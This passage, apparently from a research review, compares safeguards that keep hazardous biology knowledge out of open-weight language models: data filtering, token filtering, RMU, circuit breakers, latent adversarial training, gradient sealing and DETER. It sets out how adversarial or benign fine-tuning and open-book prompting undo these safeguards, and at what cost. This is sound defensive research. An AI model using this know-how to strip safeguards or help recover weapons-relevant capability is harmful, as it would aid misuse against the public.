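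One would expect filtering to do the most damage to a model's knowledge of harmless biology. O'Brien and colleagues included high-school and college biology among their general tests and describe the effects on those tests as minor, but their firmest claim is that they saw no net decline in abilities outside biology. Other experiments suggest that filtering out one subject somewhat weakens a model on neighbouring subjects. In *DETER*, Maria Ios Glarou and Martin Jaggi removed medical documents from the training data of four small models. The models' loss on correct answers to biology questions rose roughly a quarter to a third as much as their loss on medical answers, while their loss on general questions hardly changed.

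On plain questions, filtering does about as well as circuit breaking applied to an unfiltered model. Circuit breaking gave lower scores when the questions included answer options, and filtering gave lower scores when they didn't. The case for filtering the pretraining data of open-weight models depends more on what happens when someone retrains them.

### Did the filtered models recover?

O'Brien and colleagues fine-tuned their models, both filtered and unfiltered, on up to 305 million tokens from the papers that the WMDP questions came from. This was a well-informed attack because the training text contained the material for the test. They report that every model improved, but the filtered models remained "noticeably worse" than the unfiltered one. The unfiltered model with circuit breaking returned to the unprotected level after a little fine-tuning.

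The filtered models therefore recovered some of the missing knowledge but did not catch up with the unfiltered model. Their scores stayed flat only when the fine-tuning text was unrelated to biology. The paper's claim that they resist up to 10,000 steps of fine-tuning means that they still scored below the unfiltered model after the attack, which is how the team defines tamper resistance. The team distinguishes this from robustness, which they do not expect against an unlimited supply of good text.

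Later papers differ in how confidently they describe the result. Glarou and Jaggi call filtering "substantially more durable" than unlearning after pretraining. *Best Practices for Biorisk Evaluations on Open-Weight Bio-Foundation Models* (2025) says more cautiously that filtering has "sometimes" been robust after "some" adversarial fine-tuning. Both descriptions are consistent with a partial recovery.

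The fine-tuning ended after 305 million tokens, before the filtered models caught up with the unfiltered one, so the experiment gives only a minimum for the fine-tuning needed to catch up. That minimum depends on comparing the filtered models with an unfiltered model that was also improving. A filtered model could have passed the unfiltered model's starting score of 36% and still have trailed that model at the end. An attacker who wanted only the original model's abilities would then have needed less fine-tuning than the final gap suggests.

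O'Brien and colleagues also tested whether their choice of text had made the attack look weak. They fine-tuned instead on 80,000 of the removed annealing documents that their classifier rated most hazardous. At an equal budget of 150 million tokens, this raised scores less than the scientific papers did, especially on questions without visible options. The team adds that this difference would probably shrink if an attacker had everything the filter removed. If the removed pretraining documents were of average length, they held about 42 billion tokens, and the longest attack used less than 1% of that amount.

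### Removing tokens instead of documents

A document filter must keep or discard each document whole. Rathi and Radford found that only about 23% of documents in a large collection of educational web pages contained no medical tokens, so a document filter leaves many medical sentences in pages about other things. Their document classifier marked 18% of the pages as medical, but only about half of the tokens in those pages were medical, so the filter also discards a lot of harmless text.

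They therefore trained a classifier to label each token based on its context. They created the training examples using a sparse autoencoder, a tool that breaks down a model's activations into many separate features, some of which respond to recognisable subjects. They labelled a token medical if it strongly activated at least two medical features, then extended the label to neighbouring tokens that activated a medical feature even weakly. A developer can use the classifier in two ways. With loss masking, the medical tokens stay in the model's input, but the model isn't trained to predict them. Removal replaces them with a placeholder.

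The models, with 61 million to 1.8 billion parameters, were too small to show much dangerous ability, so the study used medicine as a proxy. The aim was to reduce performance in medicine while preserving it in biology, a neighbouring subject. At 521 million parameters, token filtering reduced performance in biology less than document filtering did for the same reduction in medicine, across a wide range of thresholds.

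Rathi and Radford express the effect as a loss of training efficiency. They take a model that used an amount of computation *C_f* on filtered text, measure its loss *L_f* on medical articles, and find the smaller amount *C_b* with which an unfiltered model would reach the same loss:

slowdown = *C_f* / *C_b*, where *L_b*(*C_b*) = *L_f*(*C_f*)

For the largest models, the slowdown was about 30-fold with document filtering and more than 7,000-fold with token removal. Rathi and Radford gave each model an amount of text in proportion to its size, so computation grows with the square of the number of parameters. Dividing the largest models' 1.8 billion parameters by the square root of the slowdown therefore gives the size of an equivalent unfiltered model, which is about 330 million parameters for document filtering and 22 million for token removal. The token-filtered model predicted medical text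 roughly as well as an unfiltered model about one-eightieth its size.

The slowdown grew with model size under both methods. The 1.8-billion-parameter models also scored near chance on two medical exams, with no noticeable loss on subjects outside biology and medicine. Their written answers could be fluent but entirely wrong. For example, when asked how to tell a cold from Covid, one token-filtered model wrote that a cold involves temperatures below 10°C.

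When Rathi and Radford flipped some of the classifier's labels at random, even a small rise in the error rate made filtering much less effective. A developer can compensate by lowering the threshold and removing more text. This works better in larger models because they can learn harmless subjects from what remains, but it reduces performance somewhat everywhere. Token classifiers trained with a single label for each document did only slightly worse than those trained with a label for each token, which would help in fields where expert labels are scarce.

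The 7,000-fold slowdown applies to learning medicine from filtered text. An attacker can supply medical text directly, so undoing the filtering need not take 7,000 times as much work. Rathi and Radford tested this by fine-tuning each model on medical articles until its loss matched the unfiltered model's. Among the largest models, document filtering required 1.5 times as many tokens as RMU, loss masking 3 times and token removal 13 times. Token removal slowed learning over 200 times as much as document filtering did, but took only about nine times as many tokens to undo. Rathi and Radford's claim that filtering is ten times more robust than unlearning therefore holds for token removal, but document filtering, the method O'Brien and colleagues used, was only modestly better than RMU.

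### Why filtering looks durable in one study and cheap to undo in another

Published results differ widely on how much fine-tuning a filtered model needs to catch up with an unfiltered one. Glarou and Jaggi found that a document-filtered model with about a billion parameters matched its unfiltered counterpart after only 100,000 tokens of fine-tuning on medical articles. O'Brien and colleagues used 3,000 times as many tokens, and their filtered models still performed worse than unfiltered ones.

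The difference in model size cannot explain this. The table shows each attack as a share of the pretraining tokens, assuming that Glarou and Jaggi followed their approximate rule of 20 tokens per parameter.

| Model | Subject of the filter | Pretraining tokens | Fine-tuning tokens | Share of pretraining | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| O'Brien and colleagues, 6.9 billion parameters, documents | Biology close to weapons work | 550 billion | 305 million | 0.055% | Still behind the unfiltered model after equal fine-tuning |
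| *DETER*, 113 million, documents | Medicine | 2.3 billion | 0.13 million | 0.006% | Level with the original unfiltered model |
| *DETER*, 1.03 billion, documents | Medicine | 20.6 billion | 0.10 million | 0.0005% | Level with the original unfiltered model |
| *DETER*, 1.03 billion, tokens | Medicine | 20.6 billion | 0.23 million | 0.001% | Level with the original unfiltered model |

The attack by O'Brien and colleagues was more than 100 times as large as the one that undid document filtering in the billion-parameter model, even when each is measured as a share of its model's pretraining.

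The difference is probably due in large part to how recovery was measured. Glarou and Jaggi count the tokens needed before the model predicts unseen medical articles as well as the unfiltered model does. But 100,000 tokens is only about 75,000 words, too few to contain the medical knowledge in a large web corpus. More likely, the model learned the style of medical articles and made better use of the medical knowledge that had slipped through the filter. O'Brien and colleagues instead asked about particular facts, which a model can seldom get right by learning a paper's style.

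The studies also use different thresholds for recovery. Glarou and Jaggi, like Rathi and Radford, stop when the filtered model matches an unfiltered model that receives no further training. O'Brien and colleagues compare it with an unfiltered model that goes through the same fine-tuning, which is harder to match. Glarou and Jaggi also used the version of the attack that recovered each model fastest. O'Brien and colleagues tuned their attacks too, but acknowledge that other attacks would probably work better, so their resistance figure could fall.

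The breadth of the subject also matters. Medicine is a very large field, and text about it appears all over the web. *DETER*'s filter removed documents containing 20% of all tokens, but the token counts by Rathi and Radford suggest that plenty of medical text would remain, and almost any medical article helps the model predict others. Biology close to weapons work is much narrower, and O'Brien and colleagues removed much more than the target text, over 8% of documents, to be sure of catching it. A model filtered this way has less left to build on, and an attacker needs text on the right topics. This favours filtering for CBRN subjects, although nobody has yet compared a broad and a narrow subject using the same models and the same attack.

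Model size has two opposing effects. One is that filtering leaves larger models further behind unfiltered models of the same size. *The Effectiveness and Durability of Pretraining Data Filtering in Protein Language Models* (2026) treats this as the most relevant earlier finding for its work on biological design models.

That paper also notes that nobody had tested how well filtering resists tampering in such models. However, the amount of fine-tuning needed to recover the filtered capability does not seem to grow with model size. In *DETER*, document-filtered models needed slightly fewer fine-tuning tokens at a billion parameters than at 113 million, so the fine-tuning needed fell about twelvefold as a share of pretraining. Rathi and Radford likewise found that larger models need proportionally less fine-tuning to recover. They also warn that the benefit of scale may reverse, since a sufficiently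 capable model might learn a dangerous skill from the few examples that the filter misses.

The two descriptions of filtering are therefore compatible. Filtering is durable compared with circuit breaking or unlearning, which leave most of the knowledge in the weights, but undoing it takes little compute compared with pretraining. It remains uncertain how much compute an attacker would need to restore facts that matter to a weapon. Researchers could narrow that uncertainty by measuring both loss and factual accuracy during the same attack on the models that O'Brien and colleagues released.

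### Is suitable text the attacker's bottleneck?

O'Brien and colleagues hope that a shortage of good training text, rather than of computing time, will hold attackers back, and some of their results support this. The filtered models learned nothing about the hazardous subject from unrelated text, and they learned less from the documents removed from the annealing text than from the specialist papers. Text that is actually dangerous may also take more expertise to assemble than a harmless stand-in.

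The cost estimate behind this hope is less convincing. The $200,000 spent on WMDP paid for expert-written questions as well as documents, and an attacker would not need the questions. The papers came from PubMed, a public database of biomedical literature, and the filter already sorts relevant papers from irrelevant ones automatically at low cost. As a precaution, O'Brien and colleagues did not release the text they had removed, but the literature is still public. Obtaining text may be a real obstacle where the crucial knowledge is unpublished or practical, but hardly one where it is spread across journals. O'Brien and colleagues acknowledge that the relationship between the effort of building a hazardous dataset and the effect of training on it is poorly understood.

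The main result does not depend on this argument, however, because the filtered models still lagged behind when the attacker already had the right papers, sorted by experts. A shortage of text would add to that protection, mainly against people with few resources, but only until someone published the text or a retrained model.

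## What happens when suppression after pretraining is added to a filtered model?

Filtered models still trailed unfiltered ones after an attacker had retrained them on relevant papers. But a user can get help from a filtered model without retraining it, by pasting a hazardous paper into the prompt. Developers can counter this by training the finished model to mishandle such text. O'Brien and colleagues did this with circuit breaking, and it worked until someone fine-tuned the model.

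### What each method preserves and what it disrupts

RMU, circuit breaking and latent adversarial training all work on activations, the lists of numbers that each layer of a model computes for every token and passes to the next layer. RMU and circuit breaking require forget text, which covers the hazardous subject, and retain text, which covers subjects the model should still handle well. In the formulas below, *x_f* is a piece of forget text and *x_r* a piece of retain text. The activations for a text *x* are *h*(*x*) in the model being trained and *h₀*(*x*) in the original model, which the trainer keeps unchanged for comparison.

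The team that built WMDP introduced RMU alongside the benchmark in 2024. Its loss, averaged over tokens, is

loss = ‖*h*(*x_f*) − *c* × *u*‖² + *α* × ‖*h*(*x_r*) − *h₀*(*x_r*)‖²

The double bars mean the length of a vector. *u* is a random vector of length 1 that the trainer picks once, *c* scales it, and *α* sets how much the retain text counts. The first term pulls the activations on hazardous text towards one arbitrary point. The second penalises any change in the activations on retain text. After training, the later layers receive nearly the same meaningless signal for every token about the hazardous subject, so their input no longer distinguishes one fact from another.

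*Forget What Comes Next* (2026) still counts RMU among the most widely used unlearning methods, although its changes are easy to reverse. *Robust LLM Unlearning Against Relearning Attacks* (2026) attributes this to the way activations in any model vary a great deal along a few dominant directions and only slightly along the many others. RMU's training acts mostly on the dominant directions. If later training on almost any text also moves activations along those directions, it could unintentionally reverse RMU's changes.

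Zou, Phan and colleagues (2024), in *Improving Alignment and Robustness with Circuit Breakers*, treat RMU as one member of a wider family and argue that a random target is neither necessary nor ideal. Their preferred loss pushes the activations on harmful text away from what they used to be:

loss = *w_f* × max(0, cos(*h*(*x_f*), *h₀*(*x_f*))) + *w_r* × ‖*h*(*x_r*) − *h₀*(*x_r*)‖

Here cos is the cosine similarity, the dot product *a* · *b* of two vectors divided by the product of their lengths. It is 1 when they point the same way and 0 when they are at right angles. The maximum with zero stops the training from pushing beyond a right angle. At step *k* of *K*, the weights are *w_f* = *β*(1 − *k*/(2*K*)) and *w_r* = *β* × *k*/(2*K*), where *β* is a constant, so training begins with disruption alone and ends with equal weight on disruption and preservation. Any later layer that read information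 from the old direction should no longer be able to read it there.

Zou and colleagues deleted the users' requests from the forget text and kept the harmful replies, so that the model would process harmful content directly. If the requests had stayed in, a model that already refuses them would have refused during this training too, and the harmful processing would not have started. On Llama 3 8B, circuit breaking cut the average rate of harmful compliance over ten test conditions from 38.1% to 3.8% and barely changed a score for conversational quality. The ten conditions included attacks on the model's activations, but none that retrained its weights.

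Latent adversarial training has a different aim, which is to find the pathways that still lead to unwanted behaviour and train against them. Earlier versions existed, but the version that matters here comes from Sheshadri, Guo and colleagues (2024), in *Latent Adversarial Training Improves Robustness to Persistent Harmful Behaviors in LLMs*. They treat the model as two parts: *f* turns a prompt *x* into activations, and *g* turns the activations into an answer. Each round of training has two steps:

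1. Find the perturbation *δ*, no longer than *ε*, that minimises *ℓ*(*g*(*f*(*x*) + *δ*), *ỹ*).
2. With that perturbation in place, adjust the model's weights to reduce *ℓ*(*g*(*f*(*x*) + *δ*), *y*).

*y* is the wanted response, *ỹ* the unwanted one, and *ℓ* the loss, which is low when the model is likely to give the response being scored. The first step searches for the small push that makes the unwanted response most likely, and the second trains the model to give the wanted response despite that push. To preserve ordinary behaviour, the trainer mixes in harmless examples or penalises changes in the model's predictions on them.

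Developers can combine latent adversarial training with other unlearning methods. Sheshadri and colleagues added it to RMU by searching for perturbations that helped the model predict hazardous text while RMU scrambled the model's processing of that text. They then attacked the resulting models by training them repeatedly on two examples from the forget text. A model that scored 62.5% on WMDP's biology questions before unlearning scored 50.3% after the attack when it had been unlearned with RMU alone, and 43.0% when latent adversarial training had been added. The standard errors, 5.8 and 7.4 points over three runs, are too large to be sure of that difference. Across both unlearning methods and both subjects they tested, the attack recovered 74.7% of the lost accuracy without latent adversarial training and still recovered 59.9% with it.

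O'Brien and colleagues used circuit breaking alone and in a new hybrid with latent adversarial training, acting at six layers spread through the network. The two versions performed about equally well overall, although the hybrid tended to resist some prompting attacks better. The team did not use TAR, a 2024 tamper-resistance method, because it takes a lot of compute, is delicate and tends to make models less fluent. They note that the hybrid is similar in structure to TAR and differs mainly in how it represents the attacker.

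In this implementation, circuit breaking trains low-rank adapters, which are small matrices added to the model's existing weights without changing them. The description of fine-tuning as a "wrapper" over unchanged capabilities is therefore almost literally true of this safeguard. In an unfiltered model, the original weights still contain everything the model learned about the hazardous subject, and the adapters only suppress it.

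### How the four versions compared

The table summarises what O'Brien and colleagues found when they compared an unprotected model with models protected by filtering, circuit breaking (with or without latent adversarial training), or both.

| Type of test | Filtering alone | Circuit breaking alone | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain questions | Stronger when answer options are hidden | Stronger when options are visible | Little change |
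| Few-shot prompts | Better than no safeguard | Better than filtering | Better than either alone |
| Automated search for a prompt | Better than circuit breaking on average | Weaker than filtering on average | Little change |
| Perturbed activations | Stronger when options are hidden | Hybrid stronger when options are visible | Better than either alone |
| Adversarial fine-tuning | Still below the unprotected model at the end | Soon undone | At most slightly better than filtering |
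| Benign fine-tuning | Unaffected | Soon undone | Not reported |
| Open-book questions | Answers well | Not reported | Answers poorly |
| Fine-tuning, then open-book questions | Fails | Not reported | Fails |

Combining the safeguards helped most clearly against few-shot prompts, which put worked examples before the question, and against perturbed activations. Both attacks are meant to draw out capabilities the model already has. Filtering reduces those capabilities and circuit breaking disrupts what remains, so some benefit from combining them is plausible.

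However, part of the benefit may have little to do with hazardous knowledge. When the answer options were hidden, filtering alone already kept the models close to guessing, so circuit breaking had little room to lower the score further. Filtered models did worse when the options were visible, and O'Brien and colleagues suspect that perturbing the activations made the models better at multiple-choice guessing. Few-shot prompts could help in the same way, since a model can learn from sixteen solved questions what right answers tend to look like, even though the examples don't contain the next answer. Circuit breaking would disrupt this guessing along with any real recall, because it scrambles the model's processing of biology questions. Worse guessing would lower the score without hindering an attacker who wants facts and has no list of options to choose from. Comparing the four versions on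 few-shot questions that require a written answer would show how much of the gain is real.

O'Brien and colleagues write only that combining filtering with circuit breaking "might offer slight improvements" against adversarial fine-tuning. This fits how the safeguards work, since fine-tuning on hazardous papers removes the circuit breaking early on, leaving an ordinary filtered model. RMU has not done much better. In other experiments, applying it to a filtered model multiplied the fine-tuning needed to recover hazardous knowledge by only 1.3 to 1.5.

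Combining the safeguards also means showing the filtered model the kind of text that the filter withheld. This is unlikely to teach the model any of the missing facts, because RMU and circuit breaking don't train it to predict that text. Models with both safeguards also did about as well on plain questions as models with only one.

### The open-book test

Circuit breaking made the most practical difference when the answer was in the prompt. The test of this used 1,000 multiple-choice questions that Claude 3.7 Sonnet wrote from biology abstracts. Each question had to have one correct answer that an expert would know without the abstract, and had to be hard for a non-expert without the abstract but trivial with it.

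The filtered models and the unprotected model all did well when the prompt included the abstract. Filtering had kept the facts out of the weights, but it hadn't affected the models' ability to read them in a prompt. Adding circuit breaking made filtered models less likely to answer correctly, even though the prompt contained the answer. Circuit breaking can do this because it scrambles the activations a model forms when it processes hazardous text, wherever that text comes from, and a filtered model still forms those activations when it reads a virology abstract.

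This is good evidence that circuit breaking adds something that filtering lacks, but three features of the test limit what we can conclude. First, O'Brien and colleagues report open-book results for the unprotected model, for filtering alone and for the combination, but not for circuit breaking alone. Circuit breaking would probably have done just as well on an unfiltered model, which would mean that filtering contributed nothing in the open-book test, but the results can't confirm this. They also can't rule out that filtering helps circuit breaking or interferes with it.

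The abstracts also came from the WMDP collection of papers, which researchers commonly use as forget text. If the circuit breaking was trained on the same papers, the test may overstate how well it works on other papers. All 1,000 questions concerned hazardous subjects, so the test does not show whether the models could still answer questions about harmless biology papers. Circuit breaking did only minor damage to performance on the general tests, but those tests did not include questions about scientific papers. A medical researcher who wants a model to summarise papers would care about this ability.

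The questions were designed to be easy to answer with the abstract available. Anyone planning real work would have to find the right papers, combine several of them and notice what they leave out, and a filtered model's ignorance of the field could hinder it at each step. The filtered models' good scores show that they can extract a stated fact, but not that a filtered model given many papers is as useful as one that knows the subject.

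For a closed model, this ability may even be an advantage. O'Brien and colleagues suggest that a company could filter the training data and then connect the model to a database of the sensitive literature only for trusted users, such as vetted researchers. Other users would get a model without that knowledge. An open-weight developer can't restrict access this way, because anyone can connect the model to any collection of text.

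### How long the combination lasts

When O'Brien and colleagues fine-tuned the models on ordinary encyclopaedia articles, circuit breaking soon stopped working, with or without latent adversarial training, while filtering kept working. They report this comparison only for models with a single kind of safeguard. But the results give no reason to expect circuit breaking to last longer on a filtered model, where it works in the same way.

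A company that fine-tunes a combined model on its own documents would probably remove the circuit breaking without noticing, leaving a filtered model that can once again read hazardous papers. If the company published that model, others could use it without doing any fine-tuning themselves.

Deliberate attackers can use the same weakness. When O'Brien and colleagues fine-tuned the models and then gave them open-book questions, no model resisted this combined attack, including those with both safeguards. Fine-tuning removed the circuit breaking, and the passage given with each question supplied the facts that filtering had withheld. The attacker therefore did not have to teach the model biology, which is the slow and uncertain part of attacking a filtered model.

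It follows that the two safeguards cover different routes, and that on a route only one of them covers, the combination lasts only as long as that one does. A simple calculation makes this clearer. Let *F* be the cost of retraining a filtered model until it knows the hazardous subject, *P* the cost of finding the relevant passages to put in the prompt, and *C* the cost of removing circuit breaking. An attacker takes the cheaper route, so

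cost with filtering alone = min(*F*, *P*)

cost with both = min(*F*, *P* + *C*)

The second line assumes that retraining on hazardous text also removes the circuit breaking, as it appears to. Adding circuit breaking therefore adds at most *C* to the attacker's work, and *C* seems to be no more than a short run of fine-tuning on ordinary text. The calculation treats the two routes as equally useful, which they may not be. If a model that has learned the subject is much more helpful than one that is only given text about it, filtering still limits the help a serious attacker gets after removing the circuit breaking.

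A shortage of good training text may not hold attackers back. Fine-tuning on ordinary text was enough to remove circuit breaking from the unfiltered model. If the same is true of a combined model, an attacker using the open-book route needs only the passages for the prompt and no hazardous training data. O'Brien and colleagues did not report open-book results after benign fine-tuning.

Circuit breaking is still useful against people who use the model as released. *C* could be prohibitive for someone who cannot fine-tune the model, or who uses it through a hosting service that does not allow fine-tuning. Adding the safeguard takes little compute compared with pretraining, and the general tests show little damage. But a developer deciding whether to publish the weights should assume that some users will soon have the filtered model without circuit breaking.

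### Could a safeguard slow the learning itself?

Circuit breaking and RMU were both designed for models that already have the unwanted knowledge. A filtered model has little to suppress, and its main weakness under fine-tuning is that it can learn what was filtered out. In *Preemptive LLM Unlearning Against Forbidden Capability Acquisition via Gradient Sealing* (September 2026), Li, Wang and colleagues address this problem with a method that tries to make a model resistant to learning a forbidden subject before anyone has taught it.

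Their argument begins with what an attacker's training does. In fine-tuning, the attacker computes a gradient *g*, which shows how to change each weight so that the model predicts the training text better, and takes a small step of size *η* against it. Li and colleagues prove that the resulting gain in forbidden ability is bounded:

gain ≤ *η* × *K* × ‖*Πg*‖ + terms of order *η*²

*Πg* is the part of the gradient along the directions that affect the forbidden ability, and *K* is a constant that limits how sharply the ability can change. Ordinary unlearning lowers the ability at release, but nothing in its loss makes *Πg* small. To illustrate this, Li and colleagues construct two toy models that give identical outputs but gain different amounts of the ability from the same training step.

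The same problem appeared in a real model that had never learned the forbidden material. RMU lowered a measure of the model's ability to 0.03 at release, and a round of fine-tuning then raised it to 0.26.

Gradient sealing is meant to shrink the gradient through the network's gates. Each gate computes a weighted sum *u* of its inputs and passes it through a curve. During training, the update to the gate's weights is proportional to the curve's slope at *u*. In the Llama and Qwen models that Li and colleagues used, the slope is 0.5 at *u* = 0, about a tenth of that size at *u* = −4, and approaches zero as *u* falls further. Training therefore barely changes the weights of a gate whose *u* is very negative.

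The method has three steps. The developer first fine-tunes a disposable copy of the model on sample text from the forbidden subject, and records which gates become more active. These are the gates that an attacker's training would probably use as well. The developer then discards the copy, returns to the original model, and trains it with the loss

loss = *L_sup* + *λ_s* × *L_seal* + *λ_r* × *L_ret*, where *L_seal* = average of max(0, *u* − *τ*)²

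The average runs over the selected gates and the tokens of the forbidden sample. *τ* is a negative threshold, so the sealing term pushes each selected gate down until *u* falls below *τ*. *L_sup* makes forbidden answers less likely, *L_ret* preserves normal behaviour, and *λ_s* and *λ_r* set the balance.

A developer who filters pretraining data already has a suitable sample in the documents the filter removed. However, the disposable copy would briefly be a model trained on hazardous text, so the developer would have to guard it.

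One experiment, by Li and colleagues, closely resembles adding suppression to a filtered model. They trained models on TOFU, a set of questions about invented authors, using 180 of the authors and withholding the other 20. They then applied each defence using some facts about the withheld authors, and attacked by fine-tuning on different facts about the same people. The table shows how much of the forbidden answers the models could reproduce midway through the attack, in per cent, where lower is better.

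| Model | No defence | RMU | Gradient sealing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2, 1 billion parameters | 16.3 | 16.2 | 12.4 |
| Llama 3.2, 3 billion | 19.4 | 19.4 | 19.9 |
| Llama 3.1, 8 billion | 19.6 | 19.8 | 18.0 |
| Qwen3.5, 2 billion | 6.7 | 6.7 | 4.4 |
| Qwen3.5, 4 billion | 26.4 | 26.5 | 21.8 |
| Qwen3.5, 9 billion | 90.9 | 92.9 | 92.9 |

RMU made almost no difference, as expected, because it works by scrambling knowledge that a filtered model lacks. Gradient sealing helped four of the six models, by between 1.6 and 4.6 percentage points. Li and colleagues stress that it had the lowest (best) score of any defence on five of the six, but two models scored even lower without any defence. One of these was the largest Qwen model, which learned more than 90% of the answers with or without sealing. Sealing worked much better on that model, with a score of 45.1, when the defender had used the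 same facts as the attacker. The protection seems to depend heavily on how well the developer anticipates the attacker's text.

There is also little sign that sealing slows learning, which was its purpose. In a longer analysis of the 2-billion-parameter Qwen model, the sealed version went from 3.4% to 5.4% over the whole attack, while the undefended one went from 6.0% to 6.9%. The sealed model gained more but stayed lower because it started lower. Li and colleagues acknowledge that they have not established slower learning. In that analysis, they had also tuned sealing on results from the same attack while leaving the competing methods at default settings, and every result comes from a single run.

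Measurements inside the network suggest why the effect is small. Sealing reduced the average slope of the selected gates by about 23% on the attacker's text, and the attack then reversed most of that reduction. In a separate test, Li and colleagues blocked all updates to the 10% of channels that looked most important for learning the forbidden facts. The model still learned about three-quarters as much as before, so most of the learning must have been possible without changing those channels.

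The hazardous biology tests used only a model that already had the knowledge. After 125 of the attack's 150 training steps, the model scored 34.1% on WMDP with gradient sealing and 34.8% with RMU, against 65.4% with no defence. The difference between the two methods is within the margin of error, and RMU did slightly better on the other two measures. The attack also looks weak, since Sheshadri and colleagues had raised the score of an RMU-treated version of the same model to about 50% with two examples.

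In principle, gradient sealing suits a filtered model better than ordinary unlearning does, because it addresses the learning that filtering still allows. The TOFU results partly support this for small models, but nobody has yet shown that it holds for a filtered model or against a long attack. Researchers could test this directly by running the same 10,000-step attack on the models that O'Brien and colleagues released, with and without sealing.

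Even a strong seal would not affect the open-book route, since reading a passage requires no change to the weights. It also would not obviously help circuit breaking survive on that route, because ordinary fine-tuning erases circuit breaking, and Li and colleagues designed sealing to leave ordinary fine-tuning intact. Their sealed models learned economics almost as well as unsealed ones.

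## Can other measures during pretraining strengthen filtering?

Suppressing a subject after pretraining does little to slow an attacker who retrains a filtered model, so some researchers have intervened during pretraining instead. Most of their methods use the documents that a filter would remove. The developer can train the model against those documents, train it on falsified versions of them, or let it learn from them in a part of the network that the developer later deletes.

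### Training against the removed documents

Glarou and Jaggi reported a large gain from training against the removed text, a method they call DETER. They used medicine as the proxy domain and trained models with 113 million to 1.03 billion parameters. The procedure has three parts:

1. A classifier ranks the documents in the corpus by how medical they are. The developer removes the highest-ranked documents, which hold 20% of the corpus's tokens, and keeps the most medical of them, about 5% of all tokens, as suppression text.
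2. The model trains on the remaining text in the usual way.
3. After every 50 ordinary steps, the model takes one step on the suppression text in the opposite direction, which makes it worse at predicting that text.

In simplified form, the two kinds of step are

ordinary step: *θ* ← *θ* − *η* × ∇*ℓ*(remaining text)

suppression step: *θ* ← *θ* + *c* × *η* × ∇*ℓ*(suppression text)

where *θ* stands for the weights, ∇*ℓ* for the gradient of the loss, *η* for the size of an ordinary step and *c* for the strength of suppression. Training that raises a loss in this way is called gradient ascent. As an unlearning method after pretraining, it tends to damage a model's general abilities, but here the ordinary steps in between protect them. Glarou and Jaggi also tried six other suppression losses at the smallest size, such as pulling the model's predictions towards a uniform guess or towards those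 of a weaker model. Plain gradient ascent gave the most resistance for the same damage. Suppression adds about 2% to the computation of pretraining and between a third and a half to the memory it needs.

An optimizer, the routine that turns gradients into changes to the weights, keeps a running record of past gradients and uses it to set the next step. Glarou and Jaggi kept one record for ordinary steps and another for suppression steps. When both kinds of step shared one record in a 113-million-parameter model, suppression looked far stronger at the end of pretraining because the loss on medical articles rose by 10.99 instead of 0.47. But the loss on biology abstracts also rose by 25.60 instead of 0.57, and nearly all of the extra loss on medical articles disappeared within the first few steps of adversarial fine-tuning. Undoing the suppression took about the same amount of fine-tuning in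 both versions, so a developer who tested the models only before fine-tuning would have picked the worse one.

The table shows results for the largest models. Changes in loss are relative to an unfiltered model before any attack, and recovery means predicting unseen medical articles as well as the unfiltered model does.

| Safeguard | Tokens needed for recovery | Multiple of filtering | Rise in loss on medical answers | Rise in loss on biology answers | Change in loss on general text |
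|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Document filtering | 0.10 million | 1 | 1.27 | 0.44 | −0.02 |
| Document filtering, then RMU | 0.15 million | 1.5 | 4.69 | 1.13 | +0.06 |
| Token filtering | 0.23 million | 2.2 | 3.04 | 1.01 | +0.06 |
| Document filtering with DETER | 2.09 million | 20.4 | 4.09 | 0.59 | +0.01 |

RMU and DETER used the same amount of medical text and did similar damage to medical knowledge before the attack, but DETER took about 14 times as much fine-tuning to undo. This is good evidence that the timing of suppression matters. DETER also did less damage to nearby biology than RMU or token filtering, although it added about a third to the damage from document filtering alone. Part of this advantage comes from the settings, because the researchers made suppression gentler and token filtering stricter for the largest model than for smaller ones. At 521 million parameters, DETER and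 token filtering harmed biology about equally.

Undoing DETER took 3 times as many tokens as undoing filtering in the smallest model and 20 times as many in the largest. However, the larger models had also trained on far more text. Undoing DETER took about 0.017% as many tokens as pretraining for the smallest model and 0.010% for the largest, so the attack did not require more training relative to pretraining as models grew.

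The benefit also looks smaller when the models are tested with questions. Glarou and Jaggi continued the attack on their two largest models until it had used 0.08% as many tokens as pretraining. At that point, the DETER models were still worse than document-filtered models at predicting the right answers to medical questions, but no worse than token-filtered models. Gradient ascent on medical documents suppresses their style along with their facts, so some of the twentyfold gain may reflect the extra training needed to relearn the style.

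Every model in the study eventually returned to the unfiltered model's loss on medical articles. At the largest size, the attacker needed about 1.6 million words of medical text, which is easy to find. *The Effectiveness and Durability of Pretraining Data Filtering in Protein Language Models* puts the computing cost of undoing O'Brien and colleagues' filter at less than $100, so even twenty times that cost would be under $2,000. Nobody has tested DETER on models the size of O'Brien and colleagues' models or on hazardous subjects.

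### Does suppression need the filter?

Glarou and Jaggi came close to the full four-way comparison by also training against medical text in models whose ordinary training still included it. At 113 million parameters, this suppression alone made the models harder to retrain on medicine. Adding the filter made them considerably more resistant for the same damage to performance on general text. The researchers suggest that without a filter, the ordinary training steps keep teaching the medicine that the suppression steps are meant to remove. They suspect that this conflict could get worse with scale, because a large model might have enough capacity to meet both training objectives and still keep the knowledge.

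This is some of the better evidence that two safeguards help each other, but it does not establish reinforcement in the strict sense. The comparison matched models by their general loss, so the strength of suppression differed between the filtered and unfiltered models. It also covers only one model size, with one fine-tuning run per setting.

When combined with filtering, suppression also depends on the filter's classifier, so one mistake can affect both. If the classifier wrongly marks a harmless biology document as highly medical, filtering removes the document from the training data and suppression trains the model against it. If the classifier misses a medical document, the model learns from it, and suppression can counteract this only if its effects spread beyond the documents it uses. Combining suppression with token filtering might help, because token filtering catches medical sentences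 in otherwise harmless documents. Glarou and Jaggi propose this but have not tried it.

### Training on false documents

O'Brien and colleagues expected that a model taught false information about a hazardous subject would be even harder to retrain than one taught nothing about it. A team at Anthropic had already reported a successful small-scale trial of the idea.

The team asked Claude 3.7 Sonnet to rewrite the WMDP collection of biology papers in two ways. The "weak" version contained errors that a non-expert would not notice. The "strong" version changed the papers radically and filled them with references to school-level cell biology. They then mixed these documents into the annealing text.

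The false documents seemed to make the models slightly slower to learn the real material during a fine-tuning attack, but O'Brien and colleagues found no compelling evidence that adding them improved on filtering alone. Before any attack, the false documents often undermined the filter by raising the filtered models' scores on the hazardous biology questions.

O'Brien and colleagues offer two explanations. The first is that the false documents were still full of biological language, and familiarity with it helped the models exploit shortcuts in the test. A model that recognises which terms belong together can often rule out an answer whose terms don't fit, even without knowing the correct one. The second is that Claude rewrote each paper separately, so different documents made different false claims about the same virus and gave the models no consistent false belief to learn.

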